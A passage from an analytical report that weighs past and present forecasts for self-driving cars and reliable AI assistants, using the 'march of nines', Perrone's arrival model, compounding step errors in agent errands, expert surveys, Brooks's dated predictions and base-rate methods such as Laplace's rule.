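Fixing the first group removes about 90 percent of all failures and takes a million miles of data. The car would then look nearly finished. Fixing the second group removes about 90 percent of the remaining failures but takes 100 times as many miles, and the third group takes 100 times as many again. The real proportions are unknown, but the pattern helps explain why a car that is impressive in its first year can still be unavailable to buy in its tenth.

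The example is pessimistic because in it a car must learn each kind of situation separately. A person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it. Patel made a similar argument to Karpathy in their October 2025 interview, suggesting that much of the past decade went into basic perception and common sense, which large AI models now provide from the start. Karpathy was not convinced that the models provide so much, because they still have many gaps. Engineers can also simulate a rare event thousands of times, but only if they have thought of it.

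A Level 4 operator can also keep its cars away from situations they cannot handle, but a Level 5 car must handle everything in the table that a typical driver could.

### The march of nines

Karpathy, who worked at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, describes progress there as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, 99 percent is the second, and 99.9 percent is the third. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before, although it removes far fewer failures. He recalls Tesla getting through two or three nines in his five years there. In about 2014, he had ridden around Palo Alto in an early Google self-driving car. He remembers the ride as perfect, and he thought then that the product was close.

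The writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that this is because doing more of what produced the last nine does not produce the next. Raising a service's reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent requires new kinds of backup and monitoring, and often a different organisation.

If the work for each nine takes the same time, the time remaining is

**T = t × log₁₀(present failure rate ÷ required failure rate)**

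where *t* is the time that each tenfold improvement takes. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years put *t* between 1.7 and 2.5 years.

| Improvement still needed | t = 6 months | t = 1.7 years | t = 2.5 years | t = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 100 times | 1 year | 3.3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |

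The volunteers who track Tesla's supervised software recorded one critical disengagement about every 340 miles in mid-2025. An ordinary car is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. If every disengagement prevented such a crash, the software needed to become almost 900 times more reliable, which is 2.9 nines, or five to seven years at Karpathy's pace. If only one in ten did, it needed 1.9 nines, or three to five years.

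The answer is much more sensitive to *t* than to the size of the gap. Misjudging the present failure rate by a factor of two changes the gap by 0.3 of a nine, or six to nine months at Karpathy's pace, while misjudging *t* by a factor of two doubles or halves the answer. Yet *t* has the least evidence behind it. Karpathy gave his figure from memory and did not say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre.

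There is also reason to doubt that *t* stays constant. By the 3/m bound, each further nine takes ten times as many miles to confirm, and in the invented example it takes 100 times as many to achieve. A fleet of fixed size would therefore take longer to reach each nine. To keep a steady pace, a company has to drive or simulate many more miles, or learn more from each one. Waymo's weekly mileage grew about sixteenfold after Koopman's calculation, so a steady pace is possible for a while.

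### Perrone's model of when cars will arrive

Perrone's formula, dated 31 December 2024, is much more elaborate. It adds up several periods, some of which overlap, and gives 2067 for private cars that drive themselves everywhere and 2081 for robotaxis in broad use.

| Period, in years from 2024 | Private car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Waiting for fast enough computers | 34.0 | 21.0 |
| (b) The first 70 percent of the reliability work, done during that wait | 7.0 | 35.6 |
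| The longer of (a) and (b) | 34.0 | 35.6 |
| The remaining 30 percent of the reliability work | 3.0 | 15.3 |
| A final test without failures | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Production and approval | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 42.9 | 56.7 |

Computing power accounts for 34 of the private car's 43 years. Perrone assumes that the car must plan around 60 moving objects at once, and that an exact plan takes 2^60 operations every tenth of a second. He reduces this to about 1 percent to allow for engineering shortcuts, such as ignoring distant traffic. The result is still about 12,000 times what a car's computer could do in 2024. If computing power doubles every two and a half years, closing that gap takes 34 years.

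Each extra object doubles the work, which adds two and a half years to the wait. Earlier in the paper, Perrone uses 50 objects as a typical figure for a busy street. Using 50 in the final calculation moves the private car's forecast arrival from 2067 to 2042.

A deeper problem is that Perrone's estimate starts from a full search for the best plan, though he agrees that real systems rarely attempt one. The mathematical result he relies on concerns the worst case of finding the best paths for many vehicles at once. A driver only needs a path that is safe enough, and people find one without examining 2^60 possibilities. Waymo's cars already drive through dense traffic with computers that fit in a car.

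For robotaxis, the date depends on how fast reliability improves. Perrone assumes that the failure rate falls as miles driven increase, in proportion to miles^(−β). With his β of 0.4, a tenfold improvement takes about 316 times as many miles. With 0.5, it takes 100 times as many, as in the invented example above. He considers 0.3 to 0.5 plausible, and the value he chooses from that range almost completely determines the date.

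| Change to the inputs | Private car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2067 | 2081 |
| Ten fewer objects | 2042 | 2081 |
| β of 0.5 | 2064 | 2051 |
| β of 0.3 | In about 21,500 years | In about 195,000 years |
| One death per fatal crash instead of two | Already assumed | 2053 |

The last row explains why robotaxis arrive after private cars, even though Perrone treats their driving as the easier part of the same job. He assumes that a fatal robotaxi crash kills two people and a fatal car crash one. For lorries he assumes five deaths, which pushes their arrival to 2253. In the United States the average fatal crash kills about 1.1 people. Perrone calls the lorry result off the charts and accepts that the model may be too conservative there.

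The final test uses the 3/m bound with a safety factor of two, which gives 844 million miles. The formula is correct, but Perrone derives it incorrectly. He first requires a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures, which leads to a distance 58 times shorter, and then replaces one logarithm with another "for convenience". He also defines broad adoption as fewer than one failure in a billion hours, but calculates with one fatality in 100 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 300 failures in a billion hours, too many even for what he calls a pilot service.

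Perrone describes his inputs as rough and invites others to replace them. The structure is worth keeping, particularly the way the slower of two parallel jobs sets the date and production and approval then add more time. The dates depend mostly on two guesses, the number of objects and β.

### Errands with many steps

Small failure rates matter far more on a long errand than on the four-step flight question that Apple gave Siri. If an errand takes 50 steps and an assistant gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. To complete 99 errands in 100, it would have to get each step right 99.98 percent of the time.

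| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent | Almost never |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent | 13 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent |
| 99.98 percent | 99.8 percent | 99 percent | 96 percent |

Going from 99 to 99.98 percent reliability means cutting errors by a factor of 50, which adds 1.7 nines. At Karpathy's pace for cars, that would take about three to four years. Software agents may improve faster. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months because errors per minute of work halve, each nine takes just under two years, or less than one year by more recent estimates. Karpathy concedes that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, but thinks that code handling people's private data has to meet standards as strict as those for driving.

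The table assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per minute, which is what independence predicts. Later results fit less well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at 50 percent success. A constant chance of failure would put its horizon at 80 percent success at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. METR's fitted curve also implies that the model would complete about 40 percent of tasks twice as long as its 50 percent horizon, compared with the 25 percent that independence predicts. Failures seem to cluster in certain tasks, including some short ones, and the agent completes other long tasks more often than independence predicts.

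Errors can also cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a long series of simple steps to carry out, along with the plan and all the facts they needed. The models were more likely to get a step wrong when their earlier output contained mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

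### When agents repair their own mistakes

The multiplication also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent with 99 percent success per step notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success over 50 steps rises from 61 to 78 percent. If it repairs 90 percent of them, its success rises to 95 percent. To complete 99 errands in 100, it has to repair 98 percent.

Whether agents can do this depends largely on how they find out that something is wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without saying which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The result shows that reviewing an answer does not always improve it, but it is weak evidence about current models, which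 developers have since trained to check their reasoning as they go.

Software provides the clearest evidence that correcting mistakes works. If each of the 535,000 lines in Claude's translation of Bun had had a 99.99 percent chance of being right, more than 50 would still have been wrong on average. The project succeeded because a compiler and a large set of tests exposed mistakes, and the agent could easily try again.

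An errand has fewer such signals. A website may report an invalid card number, but it will accept a booking for the wrong week. Most steps in an errand are easy to undo, though, since an agent that opens the wrong page can go back. If only two of the 50 steps are final, say a payment and a message, and the agent repairs every other mistake in time, it needs 99.5 percent reliability on each of those two steps instead of 99.98 percent on all 50. That is much easier to achieve, but the agent must notice mistakes such as a wrong week before it pays.

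## Weighing the dates given by experts, forecasting platforms and sceptics

Researchers, consultants and sceptics have less reason than carmakers or AI companies to name an early date, though some of them also work in the industry. They have still made large errors, setting most of their dates for cars too early and many of their dates for AI milestones in language, software and mathematics too late.

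### What vehicle experts and the public expected

In *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, Steven Underwood describes a forecast he organised in 2014 at the University of Michigan–Dearborn. He used the Delphi method: twenty specialists in robotics, cars and transport answered three questionnaires over a year and saw the group's anonymous answers between rounds. Underwood then put the questions to attendees at two conferences. At the first, a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco, 217 of about 560 replied.

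Underwood asked when each system would reach the market. For "full automation", the vehicle had to control the whole trip, on highways and surface streets, in town and country, without help from a human driver. The ranges in brackets below cover the middle half of the answers.

| System | Panel's median | Attendees' median | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle for pedestrian zones | 2016 (2015–2017) | 2018 (2016–2020) | Roughly on time, often with an attendant aboard |
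| Motorway driving, with the driver as fallback | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2019 (2018–2020) | Missed at Level 3 |
| Motorway driving, with no fallback needed | 2019 (2018–2022) | 2020 (2018–2024) | Missed for private cars |
| Motorways and surface streets, Level 4 | 2025 (2024–2028) | 2025 (2024–2030) | Met by taxis in a few cities, missed for private cars |
| Full automation | 2030 (2025–2035) | 2030 (2027–2035) | Open |

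The 2025 forecast did surprisingly well for one made 11 years ahead, since Waymo began offering motorway rides to the public in November 2025. The forecasts for private cars with the shortest lead times did worse. The panel may have trusted the carmakers' announced launch dates, which Underwood charted in the same report.

Two of the rows depend on how Underwood's wording is read. Underwood labels the first motorway system Level 3, but in one passage he says its driver must watch the road at all times, which is Level 2. General Motors began selling a Level 2 motorway system, Super Cruise, in 2017. Underwood also classes full automation as Level 5, but his preface describes a taxi that can reach "most places". A taxi service that covered most roads by 2030 but stopped for snow would fit that description without meeting the Level 5 standard.

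The agreement between the two groups is weak evidence, because Underwood showed the attendees the panel's medians before they answered. The panel members' own answers had also converged. Across all the systems, answers of "never" fell from nine in the first round to one in the third. Underwood took this as growing confidence, but people who learn that they are outliers may move their answers towards the middle. The panel never agreed on full automation, with one member saying 2019 and another saying it would never reach the market.

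The general public gave the same median year, 2030, for a much harder event. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* reports 15 online surveys from 2014 to 2019, in which 18,970 people in 128 countries estimated when most cars in their own country would be able to drive fully automatically. *When will most cars drive fully automatically?*, an analysis of the same surveys, adds that respondents at a technical university gave a median of 2040, and that people who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier years than those who had not.

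The public's forecast has effectively already failed. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle sold from now on could drive itself anywhere, these would make up less than a quarter of the total by the end of 2030.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. For each event, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and the probability that the event would happen by then. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent as the group's forecast.

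| Milestone | Number who answered | Median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 30 | 2022 | Late. One of the fastest research robots that year took about two minutes per garment. |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, from a specification and examples | 36 | 2024 | About three years early |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 31 | 2024 | Unclear, for lack of an agreed comparison |
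| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 42 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 38 | 2026 | Unclear. Chatbots still made many errors about voting rules in October 2026. |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 45 | 2050 | About 25 years early |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best student.

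The median forecast for automating truck driving was 2027, but it looks likely to happen later. The researchers counted a job as automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Aurora's driverless trucks run on fixed motorway routes in Texas, while a human driver can also be sent to a building site in Vermont in February.

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Those asked about building a payment-processing website from scratch expected AI to be able to do it by 2028. Agents can now translate a program of half a million lines, so building such a website is probably already feasible.

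The same researchers thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, but it took less than three. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, on 8 September.

Even a year before the solution, forecasters were cautious. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that collects probabilities from experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. According to Bazir, they gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030, and a 60 percent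 chance by 2040.

A single event cannot refute a 20 percent forecast, because one in five such events should happen. But the error is in the same direction as the researchers' errors on essays, code and the Putnam. A computer can practise all of these tasks without touching anything, and can also check many of its results in code and mathematics, whereas laundry and truck driving offer neither advantage.

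### How the wording moved the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are almost 70 years apart. The 2016 survey had a similar gap.

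The team could not fully explain the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents how much physical work people do. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

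A second experiment varied only the form of the question. It asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, such as 50 percent, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the median forecast was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so the team gave them equal weight.

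This 17-year difference is larger than the survey's best-known result, a shift in the median for all tasks from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. That shift was real, because the team had mixed the two forms in the same way in 2022. It also suggests how strongly such forecasts follow the news, since the median had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

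AI researchers agree more about when concrete events will happen. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. But the two groups differed by less than half a year on when machines could do truck drivers' work.

### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

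Rodney Brooks, whose yearly scorecard is cited above, published dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He marked most of them "NET" (no earlier than) a given year and a few "BY" a given date. For some events he wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

Six of his entries on self-driving had passed their dates by December 2026. Four seem to have held without dispute:

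- a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars (no earlier than 2021)
- a lane where such cars communicate and drive close together at higher speed (2024)
- a profitable garage where cars park themselves (2023)
- driverless taxi services in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive at other times (2025)

Whether Brooks's other two forecasts were right depends on how they are read. He said that no major US city would have even a restricted driverless taxi service before 2021. Waymo opened one to the public in October 2020, but in the suburbs of Phoenix rather than the city itself. He also said that driverless package delivery would not reach a small part of a major city before 2023. Nuro's small driverless vehicles began delivering pizzas in one Houston neighbourhood in April 2021, but whether that counts may depend on whether package delivery includes food.

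His next prediction to be tested is that a driverless taxi service will not operate in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. In January 2026 he thought Waymo would reach ten cities that year and would then have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo has already reached 13 or 15 metropolitan areas, some of which contain several of the 100 largest cities, but it would still have to expand very quickly to reach 50 before 2028.

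A "no earlier than" forecast is more likely to be right than a forecast of a specific year because it rules out only the early years. If a service is equally likely to start in any of the 20 years from 2025 to 2044, a forecast of "no earlier than 2030" has a 75% chance of being right, compared with 5% for a forecast of 2030 itself.

| Forecast | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| It will start in 2032 | 5 percent |
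| It will start by the end of 2032 | 40 percent |
| It will start no earlier than 2032 | 65 percent |
| It will start no earlier than 2028 | 85 percent |

A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year is safer if the forecaster names an earlier year, and it holds even if the event never happens. It can therefore be correct even if the year is much too early. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. In the first nine months of 2025 the share was under 8.5 percent. His forecast will almost certainly hold, but he now calls himself "way too optimistic".

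Such a forecast is still useful when other people are promising an earlier date. When Brooks wrote his list, General Motors was promising robotaxis in dense cities for 2019, and anyone who believed Brooks instead would have planned better. He has also made forecasts that could easily have failed. In 2019, when Musk was promising a million robotaxis, Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020.

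### Whether San Francisco's taxis count

Brooks's clearest problem is his prediction that, before 2032, no major US city would have driverless taxis that pick people up and drop them off wherever they like, even within a restricted area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, seven and a half years before that date.

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like this", but he did not score his prediction as a miss, because remote staff help the cars. Instead he introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but in which undisclosed people do part of the work. He believes that the cars need such help every few miles, though the published staffing figures are not enough to tell whether he is right.

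Brooks's own experience supports him on some points. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and found that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely stopped right at his house. In November an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep street while the truck's driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet. Brooks blocked the car on foot each time. He thinks a person would have turned round at once, and infers that the car did so only after a remote worker told it where to go.

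The objection is that Brooks changed his test after the event. In May 2019 he listed three criteria for the arrival of autonomous taxis: no human safety driver, members of the public who choose the destination and pay, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. He did not mention remote helpers. Waymo met all three criteria in San Francisco. Brooks's 2026 account of what "self-driving" originally meant excludes remote people only if they supply "control inputs". In San Francisco, Waymo's remote staff give advice that the car can reject.

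He has a better case on pick-up points. His 2018 prediction specified arbitrary stops, and in the same 2019 post he wrote that passengers must be able to go anywhere an ordinary taxi could take them. Even so, a taxi that stops round the corner is much closer to that than to the marked stops in his easier prediction. Judged by its published wording, the 2032 forecast was wrong. His argument about remote staff is stronger as a point about economics. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money, which may well be true even of a service that has already arrived.

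### His judgement of Tesla

In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Tesla's few taxis in Austin still carried safety monitors, which supported his view. He thought only Waymo and Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeeded in the United States.

The judgement was out of date in less than four months. By April Tesla was giving driverless rides in Dallas and Houston, and by November it served more cities than Zoox.

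Brooks also called the Cybercab "years away from any realistic deployment" and said he would not be surprised if it never happened. Tesla began producing the Cybercab that April. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a paper on owners who share self-driving cars, cites a report that Tesla has opened Cybercab sales to "select" customers.

Brooks could reply that the service is still patchy and its safety record is too short to judge, but neither point shows that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. His broader prediction about Waymo and Zoox runs until January 2036 and remains open.

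### What Chris Urmson meant by 30 to 50 years

Sceptics often cite Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project and then co-founded Aurora, as an insider who put Level 5 cars 30 to 50 years away. The figure spread through a May 2019 article in The Ringer, which reported him as saying that driverless cars would be slowly integrated onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks quoted the article the same month and took the figure as a date for Level 5.

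A reader replied with a longer quotation, from an interview Urmson had given The Verge that April. Urmson expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years", after which the technology would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". So he meant that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread, starting with services he expected by 2024. Brooks answered that Urmson clearly meant Level 5, but Urmson doesn't mention Level 5 in any of the quotations.

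In context, the first part of Urmson's forecast came true, since Waymo was running public services in Phoenix and San Francisco by 2024. He was too optimistic about the number of vehicles. In another interview that spring he expected tens of thousands within five years, but Waymo, the largest American operator, had fewer than 4,000 in June 2026. The rest of his forecast cannot be judged until about 2049 at the earliest.

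Brooks also argued that a machine with all of a person's abilities could drive, so if cars that can drive themselves everywhere are 30 to 50 years away, human-level AI must be at least as far off. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a similar argument from the failed car forecasts and calls self-driving "child's play" compared with artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The logic holds for a machine that can do everything a person can, but an assistant that books flights doesn't need to drive. Abilities also have not arrived in the order the comparison suggests, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem before any company could sell a car that drives itself through a snowstorm.

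### Dates now given for self-driving cars

Three industry forecasts concern Level 4 or automated driving in general. In McKinsey's latest survey, reported in *Where to next?*, industry experts expect large-scale robotaxis worldwide in 2030 and private cars that can drive themselves in cities in 2032. In the 2023 survey, the dates were 2029 and 2030. The World Economic Forum (2025) thinks large numbers of robotaxis are likely in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. S&P Global Mobility predicted in 2023 that autonomous driving would not be widespread within a decade.

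Only two of the recent forecasts put a date on Level 5. Duboz and colleagues estimated when Level 5 cars could make up 1 percent of new registrations in the European Union and the United Kingdom, or about 125,000 cars a year at recent sales. They reviewed 28 sources and drafted three scenarios, in which Level 5 cars reach that share in 2035, in 2040, or not by 2050. After interviewing seven experts in May and June 2023, they moved the middle date to 2045, although their description of that scenario still gives 2040.

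Five of the seven experts thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, so most were more pessimistic than the revised scenario, whose 2045 date matches one optimist's suggestion. Some of the doubts were about something harder than Level 5 as SAE defines it. The experts mentioned the need for suitable infrastructure and for every other vehicle to be automated, but a Level 5 car has to cope with today's roads and human drivers.

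The paper also contains a formula for how a new product spreads, the Bass model:

**n(t) = pM + (q − p)N(t) − (q/M)N(t)²**

Here *n(t)* is the number of new buyers in a year, *N(t)* the number who have already bought, and *M* the number who ever will. The term *p* measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and *q* how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. The researchers set *p* at 0.002 and adjusted *q* until the curve passed through values they had already chosen. The formula therefore describes how sales might grow after Level 5 arrives, but provides no independent evidence for the arrival date, which the researchers assumed.

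The other Level 5 dates come from Perrone's model, described above. It also gives earlier dates for a limited stage, in which paying customers use vehicles that need little or no remote supervision.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2030 |
| McKinsey | Private cars with Level 4 driving in cities | 2032 |
| S&P Global Mobility | Autonomous driving in widespread use | Not before about 2033 |
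| World Economic Forum | Large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities | 2035 |
| Brooks | Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 |
| Duboz and colleagues | Level 5 in 1 percent of new European cars | 2035, 2045 or after 2050 |
| Perrone | Limited paid service | 2051 for robotaxis, 2054 for private cars |
| Perrone | Level 5 in broad use | 2067 for private cars, 2081 for robotaxis |

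If two forecasts could both be right, they are about different events, and the gap between them need not reflect a disagreement about the evidence. McKinsey's experts could be right about robotaxis in 2030 even if no European can buy a Level 5 car in 2050. Most of the 50-year spread in the table comes from forecasters predicting different events.

The three European dates cannot all be right, because they refer to the same event. They differ because they assume different levels of research spending, consumer trust and legal coordination between governments. The middle European date differs from Perrone's 2067 partly because it marks when self-driving cars make up 1 percent of new cars, which comes well before broad use. Perrone also assumes that cars must wait decades for faster computers.

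Perrone's 2051 date for limited robotaxi service conflicts most directly with existing services, since Waymo already sells driverless rides. He could argue, as Brooks does, that such services still rely too much on remote staff.

### Dates now given for assistants

No major survey has included a question about when an assistant will complete 99 of 100 everyday tasks, so the available dates are for other events, most of which are harder to achieve.

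The forecasting platform Metaculus, where anyone can enter and revise probabilities, asks when the first "general AI system" will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In 2020 the median forecast was roughly 50 years away, but by early 2025 it was about 2031.

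Some older forecasts gave much later dates. Brooks recalls a survey of 18 AI experts for a 2018 book by Martin Ford, in which the average date for human-level AI was 2099. Brooks had answered 2200, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil 2029. Without Brooks's answer the average would have been about 2093, which is one reason to prefer medians.

| Forecast | Made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazir, reporting LEAP | 2025 | People use AI in 18 percent of work hours | 2030 |
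| Metaculus | Early 2025 | One system passes the conversation, knowledge, programming and model-car tests | About 2031 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | An agent that can work like an intern | About 2035 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047, with a 10 percent chance by 2027 |
| Experts in Ford's book | 2018 | Human-level AI | 2099 on average |
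| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Karpathy's estimate is the only one in the table for something close to a general assistant. It is compatible with the researchers' date of 2047, because an AI could do an intern's work without outperforming surgeons and electricians. The LEAP figure is about how much of their work people use AI for, and that could be far more than 18 percent even if they still checked everything it did.

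The Metaculus date is harder to interpret. The model car test requires robotic skill that an assistant doesn't need, so a useful assistant could come well before 2031. But a system could also pass all four tests and still forget a correction its user made last month. The two rows from Grace and colleagues describe nearly the same event, and the wording probably explains most of the 69-year gap between them.

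The clearest difference in evidence is between older and newer forecasts. The researchers who gave 2047 answered in 2023, before agents could finish a day's programming and before AI had solved any Millennium Prize problem. People who underestimated progress on those tasks may have underestimated it on others too. But the researchers' median date for AI installing the electrical wiring in a new house was 2040, which has not yet proved too late. AI must be able to do that wiring before it can do "every task", but not before it can serve as a general assistant.

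## Turning the record into a dated forecast

A forecaster can turn the record of past predictions into a new forecast in four steps.

1. Choose a rung on the ladder, write the arrival criterion and find the base rate for similar forecasts.
2. Adjust any date a company gives by the usual slip.
3. Extrapolate from how fast the existing product is spreading or improving.
4. Write a range of dates with probabilities, and name the observations that would change it.

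This section forecasts two events, the arrival of Level 5 cars and of unsupervised assistants. By the criterion suggested at the start, Level 5 arrives when 1,000 private buyers in one country have had 90 days with a car sold for unsupervised use on every public road there. An unsupervised assistant is one that finishes 99 of 100 everyday tasks chosen by an outsider, with no advance approval from its user.

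### A base rate from 18 failures

None of the 18 executives' forecasts on Brooks's chart that have fallen due came true, but that does not make a success impossible. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to handle such cases. After *S* successes in *T* trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at

**(S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)**

For the 18 forecasts this is (0 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2), or 5 percent. The rule treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before any evidence, then updates on the results and takes the average. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

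*Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter on forecasting methods, points out that the rule also assumes independent trials with the same chance of success. The 18 forecasts were not independent, because the executives relied on the same technical progress and watched one another. If the executives shared one mistaken belief about how hard driving is, their forecasts would all fail together. The 18 failures may therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

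| Independent forecasts that the 18 are worth | Laplace's rule | Same method, starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 percent | 4 percent |
| 6 | 13 percent | 9 percent |
| 3 | 20 percent | 13 percent |
| 1 | 33 percent | 17 percent |

Laplace's rule gives 50 percent before any evidence, and the estimate stays closer to that when there are fewer independent failures. That starting point is often much too high. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* notes that the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950, and the same chance in 2003 that the Gherkin, a London office tower, would collapse in its first year. The last column of the table starts from 20 percent instead, by adding one imaginary success and four imaginary failures. An executive's confident date for a new kind of driverless car probably has a 5 to 15 percent chance of being met, a range that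 includes Musk's record of 9 percent.

This rate should not be applied to everyone's forecasts. The literature review that Duboz and colleagues cite found that companies and investors gave more optimistic dates than policymakers, independent agencies and researchers did.

### Counting years instead of forecasts

The 5 percent is the chance that an executive's date holds, so it is little help in estimating when Level 5 will arrive. For that, a forecaster can count the years in which people have tried and failed to build it, and apply Laplace's rule. But the rule's answer depends on the unit of time, which it should not. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The rule gives a 67 percent chance that the next decade will also have no earthquake if each trial is a decade, but 52 percent if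 each trial is a year.

Their solution is to divide time into ever shorter trials. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it will not happen in the next *t* years either is

**1 ÷ (1 + t/T)**

This gives 50 percent for the earthquakes. The result for Level 5 depends on when the attempt began. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving demonstrations go back to a Carnegie Mellon truck in 1986, while Google started its project in 2009.

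| Level 5 arrives by the end of | Counting from 1986 | Counting from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 percent | 19 percent |
| 2035 | 18 percent | 34 percent |
| 2040 | 26 percent | 44 percent |
| 2050 | 38 percent | 57 percent |

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. That applies to Level 5 over the next few years, because even the self-driving private car for motorways is not yet on sale. For later decades the formula's probabilities may be too low, since it does not count any progress short of success and so treats the cars of 2026 as no closer to Level 5 than the truck of 1986.

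### Adjusting for slip

Adding the average delay of earlier forecasts is one way to correct a company's predicted date, but the average will be too low if it leaves out events that have not happened yet. These events are easy to leave out because they have no final delay, but the forecasts of them were the furthest from the truth.

Eight of the driving forecasts scored earlier show how much this matters.

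| Forecast | Due | Months late by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honda: automated driving on motorways | December 2020 | 2 |
| Musk: driverless taxis for half the US population | December 2025 | 11, and still waiting |
| General Motors: a commercial robotaxi service | December 2019 | 30 |
| Google: driverless rides for ordinary people | September 2017 | 37 |
| Uber: its own driverless taxis in 13 cities | December 2022 | 47, and still waiting |
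| Ford: Level 4 taxis in high volume | December 2021 | 59, and still waiting |
| Lyft: most rides in autonomous cars | September 2021 | 62, and still waiting |
| Musk: complete autonomy | December 2017 | 107, and still waiting |

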